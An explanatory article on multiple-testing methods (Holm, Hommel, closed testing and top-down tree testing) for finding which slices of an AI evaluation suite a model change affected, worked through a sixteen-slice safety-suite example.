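# Top-down tree testing: finding which parts of an evaluation suite an intervention changed

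## What does it mean to locate an intervention's effect in an evaluation suite?

Top-down tree testing is a statistical procedure for finding which parts of a large, nested set of measurements an intervention changed. The analyst first tests whether anything changed at all, then looks inside a group of measurements only if the test of the whole group is positive. Researchers have applied the idea to genetic data and public policy trials. AI developers face the same problem when they change a model, run it on a suite of test prompts, and want to know which kinds of prompts the change affected. The more familiar approach is to test every part separately and require stronger evidence from each to account for the number of tests, as the Holm and Hommel corrections do.

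An *intervention* here is any change to a model or system whose effect someone measures by comparing results before and after it. Examples are fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), a new system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message) and a filter on the model's answers. A *slice* is a named subset of the suite's prompts, such as one family of phishing requests within the domain of fraud. *AutoSlicer* (Liu, Rosen and Suganthan G. C., 2022) defines a slice slightly more formally as all the examples in a dataset that satisfy a given set of conditions. Locating an effect means naming the slices where results changed, with a known limit on how often such claims are wrong.

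### What a single score hides

A suite's overall score can rise while parts of it fall. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) tested two versions each of two small open models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, asking each question ten times. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3 overall and improved in economics, law and psychology, but it got worse in physics. There, it became reliably better on only 66 questions for every 100 on which it became reliably worse. Qwen 3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 overall but did worse in law. The Qwen result is less certain, because randomly shuffling the version labels could produce as many deteriorations across the benchmark as Cacioli counted.

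Larger commercial models behave similarly. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the same 900 questions, 50 times each. On a test of instruction following, GPT-5.5 scored 1.9 points higher than GPT-5.4 but did reliably worse on 8.3% of the items. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 but did reliably better on 6.7% of the items.

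Whether an intervention appears to make a model safer can depend on the benchmark. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes a Llama-8B model fine-tuned on grade-school mathematics. Its rate of harmful answers was well below the original model's on SORRY-Bench but above it on BeaverTails-Intent. When Anthropic compared Claude Mythos 5.1 with Claude Mythos 5 on its standard safety evaluations, it called the results "mixed". A developer who gets a mixed result needs a list of the slices that changed, but choosing those with the biggest differences will include a good deal of noise.

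### One slice, one test

The *null hypothesis* for a slice is that the intervention changed nothing in it. A statistical test measures how badly the data fit this hypothesis and yields a *p-value*, a number between 0 and 1 that tends to be small when the hypothesis is false. According to Hemerik's textbook *Multiple Testing* (2026), a p-value is valid if, when the null hypothesis is true, the probability of a p-value at or below any number c is at most c. So an evaluator who *rejects* the null hypothesis whenever a valid p-value is 0.05 or less will raise a false alarm at most 5% of the time when nothing changed. This cut-off is the test's level, α.

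*Power* is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when there is a real change. It grows with the size of the change and the number of prompts. A test with little power will usually miss a real change, so, as Hemerik stresses, an evaluator who fails to reject the null hypothesis has made no claim, not even that nothing changed.

When a model answers the same prompts before and after an intervention, the usual test uses the difference in score on each prompt. Suppose a grader marks each answer 1 if it is safe and 0 if it is not, and the evaluator subtracts the "before" mark from the "after" mark. If 18 answers in a slice of 100 prompts go from unsafe to safe, 6 go from safe to unsafe and 76 stay the same, the average difference is 0.12. The standard error, which is roughly how much that average would vary by chance, is the standard deviation of the differences (0.475) divided by the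 square root of 100, or 0.0475. Dividing 0.12 by 0.0475 gives a *z-score* of about 2.5.

If nothing changed, a z-score behaves like a draw from the standard normal distribution, so its absolute value exceeds 1.96 5% of the time. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives the corresponding test for two models run on the same prompts. The null hypothesis is that their average difference is zero, and the evaluator rejects it at the 0.05 level when the z-score is at least 1.96 in absolute value. A z-score of 2.5 corresponds to a p-value of 0.012. Comparing the models prompt by prompt also lets the evaluator detect smaller differences. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculated that on HumanEval, a coding benchmark of 164 problems, two models must differ by about 11 points to reach a p-value of 0.05 if the evaluator ignores that they faced the same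 problems, and by about 8 if the evaluator pairs their answers.

### Many slices, many false alarms

The 5% limit holds for one test. With 100 independent tests at level 0.05 and no real change anywhere, the probability that none of them raises a false alarm is 0.95 multiplied by itself 100 times, which is about 0.006. The probability of at least one false alarm is therefore

1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 0.99.

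Bowers, Kim and Chen (2026) begin their argument for top-down testing with this calculation in *Detecting Where Effects Occur by Testing Hypotheses in Order*. In August 2026 they withdrew several of the paper's main results, but the definitions and arithmetic used here still hold. Dependence between the tests changes the figure, but according to Hemerik the figure is usually still too high.

Automated searches run far more than 100 tests. On one dataset of electricity prices, Liu and colleagues computed results for 30,000 candidate slices and flagged those with a p-value below 0.01. If nothing were wrong with the model, 30,000 valid tests at that level would flag about 300 slices on average. The search reported 317 after dropping any that lay inside another flagged slice, and it is hard to tell from the count alone how many were real. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) describes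 an earlier system that paired its search for bad slices with a control on false discoveries.

The *family-wise error rate* (FWER) is the probability of at least one false rejection among all the tests. A procedure has *weak* control of the FWER at level 0.05 if this probability is at most 5% when no slice changed, and *strong* control if it is at most 5% no matter which slices changed.

Strong control guarantees much more than weak control. Suppose an evaluator runs one test on the whole suite and, if it is positive, declares that every slice changed. When nothing changed, this evaluator errs at most 5% of the time, so the procedure has weak control. But when the intervention has had a large effect on one slice and none on the others, the evaluator will almost always claim falsely that the others changed too. Weak control is enough to tell whether an intervention did anything, but naming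 the slices it changed requires strong control, or some other guarantee that still holds when part of the suite has changed.

Controlling the *false discovery rate* (FDR) gives that other kind of guarantee. The FDR is the expected share of rejections that are false, counting the share as zero when there are no rejections. Xu and Wu held it at 5% when they decided which questions had changed. At that rate, two false findings in a list of 40 would not be unusual, whereas strong control of the FWER at 5% means that at most one evaluation in 20 contains any false finding. Bowers and colleagues suggest controlling the FDR when someone will check the findings in a follow-up study, and the FWER when the findings lead straight to action. If no slice changed, every rejection is false and the two rates are equal.

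### The tree and its null hypotheses

Slices often nest into a *tree*, with prompt families inside domains and domains inside the suite. The tree's *root* is the entire suite, its inner *nodes* are groups of slices, and its *leaves* are single slices. In *EvalTree*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025) built such trees automatically for existing benchmarks, dividing them down to individual prompts. Their tree for a mathematics benchmark separated counting combinations and arrangements, where GPT-4o mini scored 75.1%, from analysing geometry with trigonometry, where it scored 49.1%. They tested nodes one after another for weak performance, without correcting for the number of tests.

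Each node has a *node null*, the hypothesis that the intervention changed nothing in any slice below that node. At a leaf, the hypothesis covers only that leaf's slice. Bowers and colleagues define it the same way for policy trials, with groups of trial participants in place of prompts.

A parent's node null is true exactly when the node nulls of all its children are true. For example, the domains together contain exactly the slices in the suite, so nothing changed in the suite if and only if nothing changed in any domain. In Hemerik's terms, the parent's hypothesis is the intersection of its children's hypotheses, so it is false if any of them is false. A change in a single phishing family therefore makes the node nulls of that family, the fraud domain and the root all false.

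A node null is a stricter claim than "the average stayed the same". If an intervention makes a model safer on fraud and less safe on self-harm by the same amount, the suite's average doesn't change, but the root's node null is false.

If the root's null is false, at least one child's null must be false too, but the evaluator may not have enough evidence to reject any child's null, even after rejecting the root's. The rejection at the root may also be a false alarm, which happens 5% of the time when the root's null is true.

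### A suite of sixteen slices

The same invented example illustrates all the methods. A safety suite has four domains, each with four prompt families, and each family has 100 prompts. The 16 families are the slices. An evaluator runs all 1,600 prompts before and after a safety fine-tune and computes a z-score for each slice, where a positive score means more safe answers after the fine-tune. The fine-tune changed all four fraud families and nothing else, but the evaluator doesn't know this. The tree has 21 nodes (one root, four domains and 16 slices), each with its own null hypothesis. Six of these nulls are false, namely the ones for the root, the fraud domain and its four families.

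| Node | z-scores of its slices | Sum | Pooled z-score | Real change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (fraud) | 2.5, 2.4, 2.2, 2.0 | 9.1 | 4.55 | Yes |
| B (cyber) | 1.6, 1.3, 0.9, 0.5 | 4.3 | 2.15 | No |
| C (self-harm) | 0.4, −0.6, −0.9, −1.2 | −2.3 | −1.15 | No |
| D (privacy) | 0.2, −0.3, −0.8, −1.1 | −2.0 | −1.00 | No |
| Whole suite | all 16 | 9.1 | 2.275 | Yes, in A |

An evaluator who applied a threshold of 1.96 to each slice without correcting for the number of tests would flag exactly the four fraud families, but only by luck. With 12 unchanged slices and independent tests, the same rule raises at least one false alarm in about 46% of such evaluations.

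The *pooled z-score* in the table is the evidence for a node as a whole. To get it, the evaluator adds up the z-scores of the slices below the node, keeping their signs, and divides by the square root of the number of slices:

pooled z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_k) / √k.

The square root is there because chance variation partly cancels in a sum. If nothing changed, each z-score has variance 1, the sum of k independent z-scores has variance k, and dividing by √k brings the variance back to 1. The evaluator can then compare the result with the same 1.96 threshold as before. This is Stouffer's method, and *Powerful Statistical Inference for Nested Data Using Sufficient Summary Statistics* presents it as a test of the hypothesis that all the individual null hypotheses are true, which is a node null.

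Pooling helps most when several slices shift in the same direction. *Candidate pathways and genes for prostate cancer* combines studies of gene activity in the same way, because results that are too weak to be significant individually can be significant together. In the fraud domain, the four families' z-scores sum to 9.1. Dividing by the square root of 4 gives a pooled z-score of 4.55, with a p-value of about 0.000005, compared with 0.012 for the best single family.

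For the whole suite, the sum is again 9.1 because the z-scores of the 12 unchanged slices happen to add up to zero, but the divisor is now 4. The pooled z-score is 2.275, half of what it was for fraud alone, and the p-value is 0.023. Unchanged slices dilute the evidence from changed ones, and slices that moved the other way can cancel it. If self-harm had been the mirror image of fraud, with z-scores from −2.0 to −2.5, the suite's pooled z-score would have been 0.575, and the evaluator would have seen nothing unusual at the root despite two changed domains. The cyber domain gives a false positive, since its pooled z-score of 2.15 is beyond 1.96 although the fine-tune changed nothing there.

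The value of 2.275 at the root lets the evaluator reject, at level 0.05, the hypothesis that the fine-tune changed nothing anywhere in the suite. The change could be in one prompt family or in all 16, and the root result can't be used to tell which.

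## How do the Holm and Hommel corrections work?

The Holm and Hommel procedures take one p-value per slice and correct for the number of tests. They are *flat corrections*: they treat all slices alike and ignore how the slices nest. Both give strong control of the FWER, so an evaluator can use them to identify individual slices that changed.

The Holm and Hommel corrections both improve on the Bonferroni correction. With m slices and a permitted error of α, an evaluator using Bonferroni rejects a slice's null hypothesis only if its p-value is at most α/m. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (Boole's inequality), so the m tests together raise a false alarm with probability at most α, regardless of how the tests depend on each other.

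### Holm's procedure

Bonferroni's threshold allows for m possible false alarms, but slices that really changed can't produce any. Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, showed how to relax the threshold as rejections accumulate:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with α/m. If it is larger, stop without rejecting anything. Otherwise reject that slice's null hypothesis.
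3. Compare the second smallest with α/(m−1), the third with α/(m−2), and so on, rejecting as long as each p-value is at or below its threshold.
4. At the first p-value above its threshold, stop and reject nothing further.

Suppose four slices have p-values of 0.005, 0.015, 0.040 and 0.045, and α = 0.05. Holm's thresholds are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so the procedure rejects the first two null hypotheses and stops at the third. It doesn't reject the fourth, even though that p-value is below its threshold, because it has already stopped. Bonferroni would reject only the first.

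This procedure gives strong control however the p-values are related. Suppose t of the slices did not change. By Boole's inequality, the probability that any of their p-values is at or below α/t is at most α. If none is, consider the first unchanged slice in the sorted list. Only changed slices can come before it, and there are at most m − t of those. At least t p-values therefore remain when the evaluator reaches it, so its threshold is at most α/t. Its p-value is above that, so the procedure stops without a false rejection.

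How much Holm's procedure gains over Bonferroni depends on how many slices changed unmistakably. Holm considered ten independent tests in which four effects were absent, four were huge (six standard errors) and two were moderate (three standard errors). Bonferroni detected both moderate effects with probability 0.439, and Holm's procedure did so with probability 0.565. The gain can also be zero. In data on house sales that Hemerik analysed, Bonferroni rejected 36 of 279 null hypotheses, which raised Holm's threshold from 0.00018 to 0.00021, but the next p-value was 0.00024, so Holm's procedure rejected no more hypotheses than Bonferroni.

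### The Simes test and Hommel's procedure

Hommel's procedure uses the Simes test, which is more powerful than Bonferroni's for testing the combined hypothesis that nothing changed in any of n slices. Bonferroni compares only the smallest p-value with α/n. The Simes test also compares the second smallest with 2α/n, and so on up to the largest, which it compares with α. If any p-value is at or below its threshold, the evaluator rejects the combined hypothesis. For example, if two slices each have a p-value of 0.04 and α is 0.05, Bonferroni's test doesn't reject the hypothesis because neither p-value is at or below 0.025, but the Simes test does because the second p-value is below 0.05.

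A positive Simes test does not identify which slices changed. For exploratory use, Simes suggested rejecting every null hypothesis up to the last one in the sorted list that met its threshold. Hommel (1988), in *A stagewise rejective multiple test procedure based on a modified Bonferroni test*, calculated that with 100 independent tests, of which 50 have overwhelming effects and 50 have none, this rule makes at least one false rejection with probability 0.725.

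Hommel's own procedure has strong control:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Run the Simes test on all m of them, then on the m−1 largest, then on the m−2 largest, and so on. Stop at the first group that the Simes test does not reject, and call its size j.
3. If the Simes test rejects every group, reject all m null hypotheses. Otherwise, reject each null hypothesis whose p-value is at most α/j.

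In symbols, with p₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ p₍ₘ₎, j is the largest number for which

p₍ₘ₋ⱼ₊ₖ₎ > kα/j for every k from 1 to j.

Hommel gives an example with ten p-values: 0.0021, 0.0074, 0.0093, 0.0106, 0.0121, 0.0218, 0.0238, 0.0352, 0.0466 and 0.0605. Holm's procedure rejects only the first null hypothesis, since 0.0074 is above 0.05/9. In Hommel's procedure, the Simes test rejects the groups of the ten, nine, eight, seven and six largest p-values. It does not reject the group of the five largest, because each is above its threshold (0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05). So j is 5, the final threshold is 0.05/5 = 0.01, and the procedure rejects the three null hypotheses with p-values below 0.01.

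Hommel's procedure rejects everything that Holm's does and sometimes more, but its results are less stable because a higher p-value for a hypothesis that was not rejected can undo the rejection of another. In Hommel's example, if the seventh p-value were 0.0251 instead of 0.0238, the Simes test would no longer reject the group of six. The final threshold would drop to 0.0083, so the evaluator would lose the third rejection, which has a p-value of 0.0093. With Holm's procedure, raising the p-value of a hypothesis that was not rejected leaves the result unchanged, as Gandy and Hahn note in *A Framework for Monte Carlo based Multiple Testing* (2014).

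### What Hommel's procedure assumes

Hommel's extra rejections require an assumption about how the p-values depend on each other. The Simes test must reject the combined hypothesis for the unchanged slices with probability at most α. Simes proved that this probability is exactly α if the p-values are independent and uniformly distributed. He conjectured that it stays at or below α under positive dependence, and *On the Simes inequality and its generalization* (2008) gives a condition under which this holds. Roughly, a high value of one test statistic must make high values of the others more likely. Normally distributed statistics with no negative correlations meet the condition, according to *Multiple testing under negative dependence* (2022). With negative correlations, the error rate can exceed α even for two tests.

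These results don't fully cover an evaluator who looks for changes in both directions. As of November 2026, it was an open question whether the Simes test is valid for two-sided tests of normally distributed statistics whatever their correlations. Zhang (2026), in *Exact Simes inequalities for two-sided Gaussian tests*, proved that it is valid for three tests at level 0.05, and for any larger fixed number of tests at all sufficiently small levels. Zhang could not say whether 0.05 is small enough, so there is no proof at that level for a suite of 16 slices with arbitrary correlations.

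The risk seems small in practice. Hommel simulated all ten comparisons between five groups, which depend heavily on each other, and found that the Simes test rejected a true combined hypothesis about 4.4% of the time at a nominal 5%. Hemerik calls the assumption very mild and says it is hard to find a kind of dependence that violates it. An evaluator who won't rely on it can use Holm's procedure or a robust version of Hommel's. *A shortcut for Hommel's procedure in linearithmic time* (Meijer, Krebs and colleagues, 2017) describes the robust version, which divides the Simes thresholds for n slices by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. For 16 slices this sum is about 3.4, so the extra safety greatly reduces the power to detect changes.

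### Closed testing

Both procedures are special cases of *closed testing*, which Marcus, Peritz and Gabriel introduced in 1976. The evaluator forms a combined hypothesis, "nothing changed in any of these slices", for every set of slices, and chooses a *local test* for each. Each local test must be valid at level α but needs no correction for the other tests. The evaluator then rejects a hypothesis only if the local tests reject it and every combined hypothesis that includes it. To claim that a phishing family changed, for example, the evaluator has to reject "nothing changed" for every set of slices that includes that family.

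To see why this gives strong control, let T be the set of all slices that did not change. The combined hypothesis for T is true, so its local test rejects it with probability at most α. Any other true hypothesis covers only slices in T, so the evaluator can reject it only if the local test for T also rejects. The probability of any false rejection is therefore at most α, whichever slices make up T. The evaluator does not have to know T, because the procedure tests every set of slices, including T.

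With three slices there are seven sets:

```
                 {1,2,3}
               /    |    \
        {1,2}     {1,3}     {2,3}
          |   \ /       \ /   |
          |    X         X    |
          |   / \       / \   |
         {1}       {2}       {3}
```

Each line runs from a set down to a smaller set it contains. To reject the hypothesis for slice 2, the evaluator must reject {2}, {1,2}, {2,3} and {1,2,3}. Suppose a suite consisted only of the three fraud families from the running example, with z-scores of 2.4, 2.2 and 2.0, which give p-values of 0.0164, 0.0278 and 0.0455.

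| Nothing changed in | Bonferroni local test | Simes local test |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | Rejects (0.0164 ≤ 0.0167) | Rejects |
| 1 and 2 | Rejects (0.0164 ≤ 0.025) | Rejects |
| 1 and 3 | Rejects (0.0164 ≤ 0.025) | Rejects |
| 2 and 3 | Does not reject (0.0278 > 0.025) | Rejects (0.0455 ≤ 0.05) |
| 1 | Rejects (0.0164 ≤ 0.05) | Rejects |
| 2 | Rejects (0.0278 ≤ 0.05) | Rejects |
| 3 | Rejects (0.0455 ≤ 0.05) | Rejects |

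With Bonferroni local tests, the evaluator can claim a change only in slice 1, because claiming one in slice 2 or 3 would require rejecting the set {2,3}, and the test doesn't reject it. With Simes local tests, the evaluator can claim a change in all three. Holm's procedure, run directly on the three p-values, gives the same result as the Bonferroni tests, and Hommel's gives the same result as the Simes tests.

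This agreement holds for any p-values. Among the sets that contain the slice with the smallest p-value, the whole suite is the hardest for Bonferroni's test to reject, because its threshold, α/m, is the lowest. Once the evaluator has rejected that slice's hypothesis, the test has therefore rejected every set that contains the slice. To reject the hypothesis for the slice with the second smallest p-value, the test then only has to reject the sets that contain it but not the first slice. The largest has m−1 members, so the threshold is α/(m−1). Repeating the argument gives Holm's whole sequence.

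For Hommel's procedure, j is the size of the largest set that the Simes test does not reject, so the test rejects every set with more than j members. If a slice has a p-value of α/j or less, it meets the first Simes threshold in every set of j or fewer members that contains it, so closed testing rejects its hypothesis. Meijer and colleagues prove the converse, that closed testing does not reject the hypothesis of a slice with a p-value above α/j. They swap the slice into the set of size j that the Simes test did not reject, and show that the test does not reject the new set either.

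Sixteen slices form 65,535 sets, and the number doubles with each extra slice. Holm's procedure replaces the tests of these sets with at most 16 comparisons. Hommel's original shortcut takes time proportional to the square of the number of hypotheses. The standard software needed more than five hours for half a million hypotheses, until Meijer and colleagues found a much faster algorithm. *FACT* (Dobriban, 2018) gives a shortcut for any local test that depends only on the p-values in the set and still rejects if one of them gets smaller. For each set size, the evaluator needs to test only one set, which contains the slice of interest and the slices with the largest other p-values.

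Closed testing can also reject a combined hypothesis without rejecting any of its members. *Simultaneous Control of All False Discovery Proportions in Large-Scale Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (Goeman, Meijer and colleagues, 2017) describes this pattern. For example, if four slices have p-values of 0.026, 0.028, 0.030 and 0.4, the Simes version rejects "nothing changed" for every pair among the first three slices but for no single slice. The same tests also give a lower bound on the number of changed slices in a group.

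### Four changed slices and no rejections

In the full suite of 16 slices, the five smallest p-values and their thresholds are:

| Slice | z-score | p-value | Holm threshold | Simes threshold for all 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 2.5 | 0.0124 | 0.0031 | 0.0031 |
| Fraud | 2.4 | 0.0164 | 0.0033 | 0.0063 |
| Fraud | 2.2 | 0.0278 | 0.0036 | 0.0094 |
| Fraud | 2.0 | 0.0455 | 0.0038 | 0.0125 |
| Cyber | 1.6 | 0.1096 | 0.0042 | 0.0156 |

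Holm's procedure stops at the first comparison, because the smallest p-value, 0.0124, is about four times the threshold. Hommel's procedure starts with all 16 p-values, and every one of them is above its Simes threshold. So j is 16, the final threshold is 0.05/16 = 0.0031, and Hommel's procedure rejects nothing either. Neither correction detects any of the four slices that the fine-tune changed.

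To pass the first threshold, a slice needs a z-score of about 2.96. The strongest fraud family was close. Its z-score would have been 2.98 if 19 of its 100 answers had become safe and 5 unsafe, instead of 18 and 6. But detecting it would hardly help detect the others, since the next p-value threshold is only 0.0033.

Both corrections use only the sorted p-values, so the outcome would be the same if the four fraud results were scattered over four domains, or if two of them were changes for the worse. The pattern in the fraud domain is much more unusual than any single result in it. If nothing had changed and the tests were independent, all four families of a given domain would have p-values of 0.05 or less about six times in a million. A rule based on individually extreme slices can't use this pattern. The Simes test takes some account of several small p-values, but the fourth smallest of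 16 would have to be 0.0125 or less, and here it is 0.0455. Dobriban recommends Bonferroni or Simes local tests when there are a few large effects, and tests that combine many p-values when there are many moderate ones.

### Pooled evidence in closed testing

The pooled z-score is a natural candidate for such a combined test, since it is 4.55 for the fraud domain. Under closed testing, though, the evaluator must reject "nothing changed" for all 4,096 sets that contain the four fraud families, with or without any of the 12 other slices. Among sets of the same size, the hardest to reject is the one that adds the slices with the lowest z-scores, because they lower the pooled score the most.

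| Slices in the set | Sum of z-scores | Pooled z-score |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud only | 9.1 | 4.55 |
| Fraud and the lowest other slice | 7.9 | 3.53 |
| Fraud and the 2 lowest | 6.8 | 2.78 |
| Fraud and the 3 lowest | 5.9 | 2.23 |
| Fraud and the 4 lowest | 5.1 | 1.80 |
| Fraud and the 6 lowest | 4.2 | 1.33 |
| Whole suite | 9.1 | 2.275 |

With four slices added, two from self-harm and two from privacy, the pooled z-score is 1.80. This is below 1.96, so the evaluator can't reject the fraud domain's node null, even though the local tests for the fraud domain alone and for the whole suite both reject. The added slices have z-scores between −0.8 and −1.2, well within the range of chance.

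This happens because positive and negative z-scores cancel. Dobriban also mentions the chi-squared test, which sums squared z-scores, so a negative score can't offset a positive one. For the whole suite, the sum of squares is 30.9, and the 5% cut-off for 16 independent slices is 26.3. Every set that contains the fraud domain exceeds its own cut-off. The narrowest margin is for a set of 13 slices, with a sum of 25.2 and a cut-off of 22.4. If the slices are independent, closed testing with this local test therefore rejects the fraud domain's node null with strong control. It still can't reject the null for any individual fraud family. The strongest family fails when tested together with the two slices whose z-scores are closest to zero, where the sum is 6.4 and the cut-off is 7.8.

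An evaluator who only wants to know which domains changed can simply apply Holm's procedure to the four domains' pooled p-values. Fraud, at 0.000005, is far below the first threshold of 0.0125. Cyber, at 0.032, is above the second threshold of 0.0167, so the procedure stops there and avoids the false positive that the uncorrected test produced. This correction covers only the four domain tests, so the 5% limit on false rejections would no longer hold if the evaluator went on to test the families inside a rejected domain at 0.05 each.

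## How does top-down testing work, and where do false discoveries get in?

Top-down testing covers the whole tree, from the suite through the domains to the single families. It uses the tree to decide which hypotheses to test at all, and its simplest version makes no correction for the number of tests. If "rejecting a node" is short for rejecting its node null, the rule is:

1. Test the root at level α. If the test does not reject it, stop and report nothing.
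2. If the test rejects the root, test each of its children at level α.
3. Continue in the same way below every node that the test rejects. Below a node that it does not reject, test nothing.
4. Report every node rejected on the way down.

Ehm, Kornmeier and Heinrich (2010), in *Multiple testing along a tree*, use the same top-down search to find when two brain recordings differ, but with stricter significance levels lower in the tree. They split the recording period into halves, then quarters, and so on, and stop searching any stretch where the test detects no difference.

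In the running example, the descent with α = 0.05 at every node gives these results:

| Node | Pooled z-score | p-value | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole suite | 2.275 | 0.023 | Rejects, correctly |
| A (fraud) | 4.55 | 0.000005 | Rejects, correctly |
| B (cyber) | 2.15 | 0.032 | Rejects, falsely |
| C (self-harm) | −1.15 | 0.25 | Does not reject |
| D (privacy) | −1.00 | 0.32 | Does not reject |
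| Four fraud families | 2.0 to 2.5 | 0.012 to 0.046 | Rejects all four, correctly |
| Four cyber families | 0.5 to 1.6 | 0.11 to 0.62 | Rejects none |

The evaluator runs 13 tests instead of 21 and finds all four changed slices, where Holm and Hommel found none. But the evaluator also falsely reports a change somewhere in the cyber domain. The evaluator can't tell that this is a mistake from the lack of any significant cyber family, because a small real change spread over the four families could produce the same result.

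### If nothing changed

The descent weakly controls the FWER. If the intervention changed nothing, every node null is true and every rejection is false. The evaluator must reject the root before rejecting any other node, and a valid test at level α rejects a true root null with probability at most α. So the probability of any false rejection in the tree is also at most α, however many slices there are.

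Bowers and colleagues prove the result this way, and it still holds after their August 2026 correction. The proof doesn't use the tests below the root, so when nothing changed, the FWER is at most α even if those tests are invalid or depend on each other in any way.

To illustrate the theorem, Bowers and colleagues simulated the descent 10,000 times on each of several trees, which had 4 to 262,144 leaves and 2 to 100 children per node. They drew the p-values at random, with every null hypothesis true. For each number of children, the highest FWER was between 0.048 and 0.055, about what chance variation around 0.05 would produce. The simulations had to agree with the theorem, because a run contains a false rejection exactly when the root's p-value is 0.05 or less.

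About 95% of runs therefore also ended after a single test, even on the largest trees. The paper's reported averages of 1.008 to 2.498 tests per run look too low. When each node has 100 children, the 5% of runs that get past the root each add at least 100 tests, which brings the average to at least 6.

### If something changed

The proof fails when the root's null is false. Rejecting the root is then correct, and the root test no longer limits false rejections among the nodes below. The evaluator then tests every child of the root at the full 5%, including the children where nothing changed.

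Bowers and colleagues work out the simplest case, in which the evaluator is certain to reject the root and the tests of its children are independent. If the root has five children and four of them are unchanged, the probability of at least one false rejection is

1 − 0.95^4 ≈ 0.19.

With ten children, of which nine are unchanged, the chance of at least one false alarm is 0.37. A deeper tree can only raise this chance, because the evaluator may test more unchanged nodes lower down. Higher statistical power, which normally has nothing to do with false alarms, also makes them more likely here, because the evaluator tests unchanged nodes more often when the root test detects a real change more reliably.

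Only a minority of unchanged nodes matter. These are the *exposed nulls*, the unchanged nodes whose parent contains a real change. In the running example, 15 of the 21 node nulls are true, but only three are exposed, those of the cyber, self-harm and privacy domains. The other 12 belong to the families inside these domains, and they aren't exposed because their parents are unchanged.

Only exposed nulls matter because any false rejection in a tree with a real change comes with the false rejection of an exposed null. If the evaluator falsely rejects a node, the descent rule means they must already have rejected every node above it. Some node on the path from the root to the falsely rejected node is the first whose null is true. If that first node is the root, nothing changed anywhere and the weak-control proof applies. Otherwise, its parent's null is false, so it is an exposed null, and the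 evaluator has rejected it.

Ehm and colleagues gave this argument in 2010. It holds whatever the tests' power and however they depend on each other. By Boole's inequality, the FWER is at most α times the number of exposed nulls, which depends on where the changes fall. The next table gives the FWER for the 16-slice suite, assuming the tests are independent and never miss a real change.

| Slices that changed | Where a first false rejection can occur | FWER |
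|---|---|---|
| None | The root | 5% |
| All four fraud families | 3 domains | 14% |
| One fraud family | 3 domains and 3 fraud families | 26% |
| One family in each domain | 12 families | 46% |
| All 16 | Nowhere | 0% |

When one family changes in each domain, the 46% is the same as the evaluator would get by testing all 16 slices at 0.05 with no correction and no tree. The tree keeps errors down only when the evaluator can skip whole unchanged branches.

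Simulations by Bowers and colleagues show the same dependence on exposed nulls. In one tree with 64 leaves, the root has four children, and every leaf below one of them changed. The other three children are exposed nulls, and the descent made a false rejection in 14.7% of 10,000 runs, close to the 14.3% the formula predicts. Another tree has 256 leaves and splits in two at every node, and all 128 leaves in one half changed. It has far more unchanged leaves than the first tree but only one exposed null, the node at the top of the unchanged half, and its FWER was about 5%.

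Using binary splits does not control the FWER in general. Ehm and colleagues consider a binary tree where only one leaf has changed. Each split on the way down to that leaf also tests one unchanged sibling, so the chance of at least one false discovery grows with each level. If the evaluator tests at 0.05 throughout and never misses the real change, five splits give an FWER of about 23%.

### Errors above the leaves

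An evaluator who looks only at the leaves may not notice these errors. Bowers and colleagues simulated a trial modelled on the Detroit Promise Program, which offered support to students at five community colleges. They divided the students into 44 blocks, nested in cohorts and colleges, and gave nine blocks in one college a moderate effect. The unadjusted descent falsely rejected at least one block in 3.8% of the simulations, and at least one college, cohort or block in 7.7%. The errors started mainly at the four unchanged colleges, which correspond to the cyber domain in the running example.

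The relevant error rate, 3.8% or 7.7%, depends on what the evaluator reports. "Something changed in cyber" is also a claim, and a developer may well act on it. Even if the evaluator reports only single slices, the descent doesn't guarantee an error rate of at most 5%, because the exposed nulls can be slices, as in the table rows with 26% and 46%.

A false rejection higher up can also lead to others below it. In one simulated dataset with a larger effect, the descent rejected Schoolcraft College, where nothing had changed, with a p-value of 0.020. It then rejected one of the college's cohorts (0.001) and two blocks in that cohort (0.016 each). These tests all used some of the same students, so the chance imbalance that made the college look affected was still present in the cohort and block tests. The FWER counts all four false rejections as a single error, but someone using the results to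 decide where to investigate would be misled about the cohort and both blocks as well as the college.

### A chain is safe, but a tree is not

Testing in order needs no correction for some ordered hypotheses, but not all. Rosenbaum (2008), in *Testing hypotheses in order*, considers cases where a researcher wants to test one hypothesis only after rejecting certain others, and shows that the ordering makes it simpler to control the probability of any false rejection. The clearest case is a *chain*, a sequence in which each hypothesis, if true, makes all the later ones true.

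In *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments*, Liu and Zhong (2026) use a chain of hypotheses to study how long the effects of a price change last. In a switchback experiment, a ride-hailing company might switch a whole city between two fares over successive blocks of time, and an earlier fare may still affect later rides because it changed where the drivers are. The first hypothesis is that no effect lasts beyond some short period, and each later hypothesis makes the same claim for a slightly longer period. If no effect lasts beyond 200 ride requests, none lasts beyond 300 either. The researcher starts with the shortest period, tests each hypothesis at the full α, and stops at the first one that the test does not reject.

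This has strong control. If every hypothesis in the chain is false, no false rejection is possible. Otherwise, the researcher can't make a false rejection without rejecting the first true hypothesis in the chain, and the probability of rejecting that one is at most α.

Bowers and colleagues point out that every path from the root of a tree to a leaf is a chain. An evaluator who decided in advance to test only the whole suite, then fraud, then one phishing family could run each test at the full 5% level. This would not work if the evaluator chose the path after looking at the domains' p-values, because that choice favours whichever domain happens to look unusual.

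A tree with several branches can have a first true hypothesis on each branch. In the running example, the paths into cyber, self-harm and privacy each have one, and each one gives the evaluator a separate 5% chance of error. Wilson (2026), in *Interpretable and Validatable Uplift Modeling*, treats the chain as a tree in which no hypothesis has more than one child. When a hypothesis has several children, Wilson divides its level among them.

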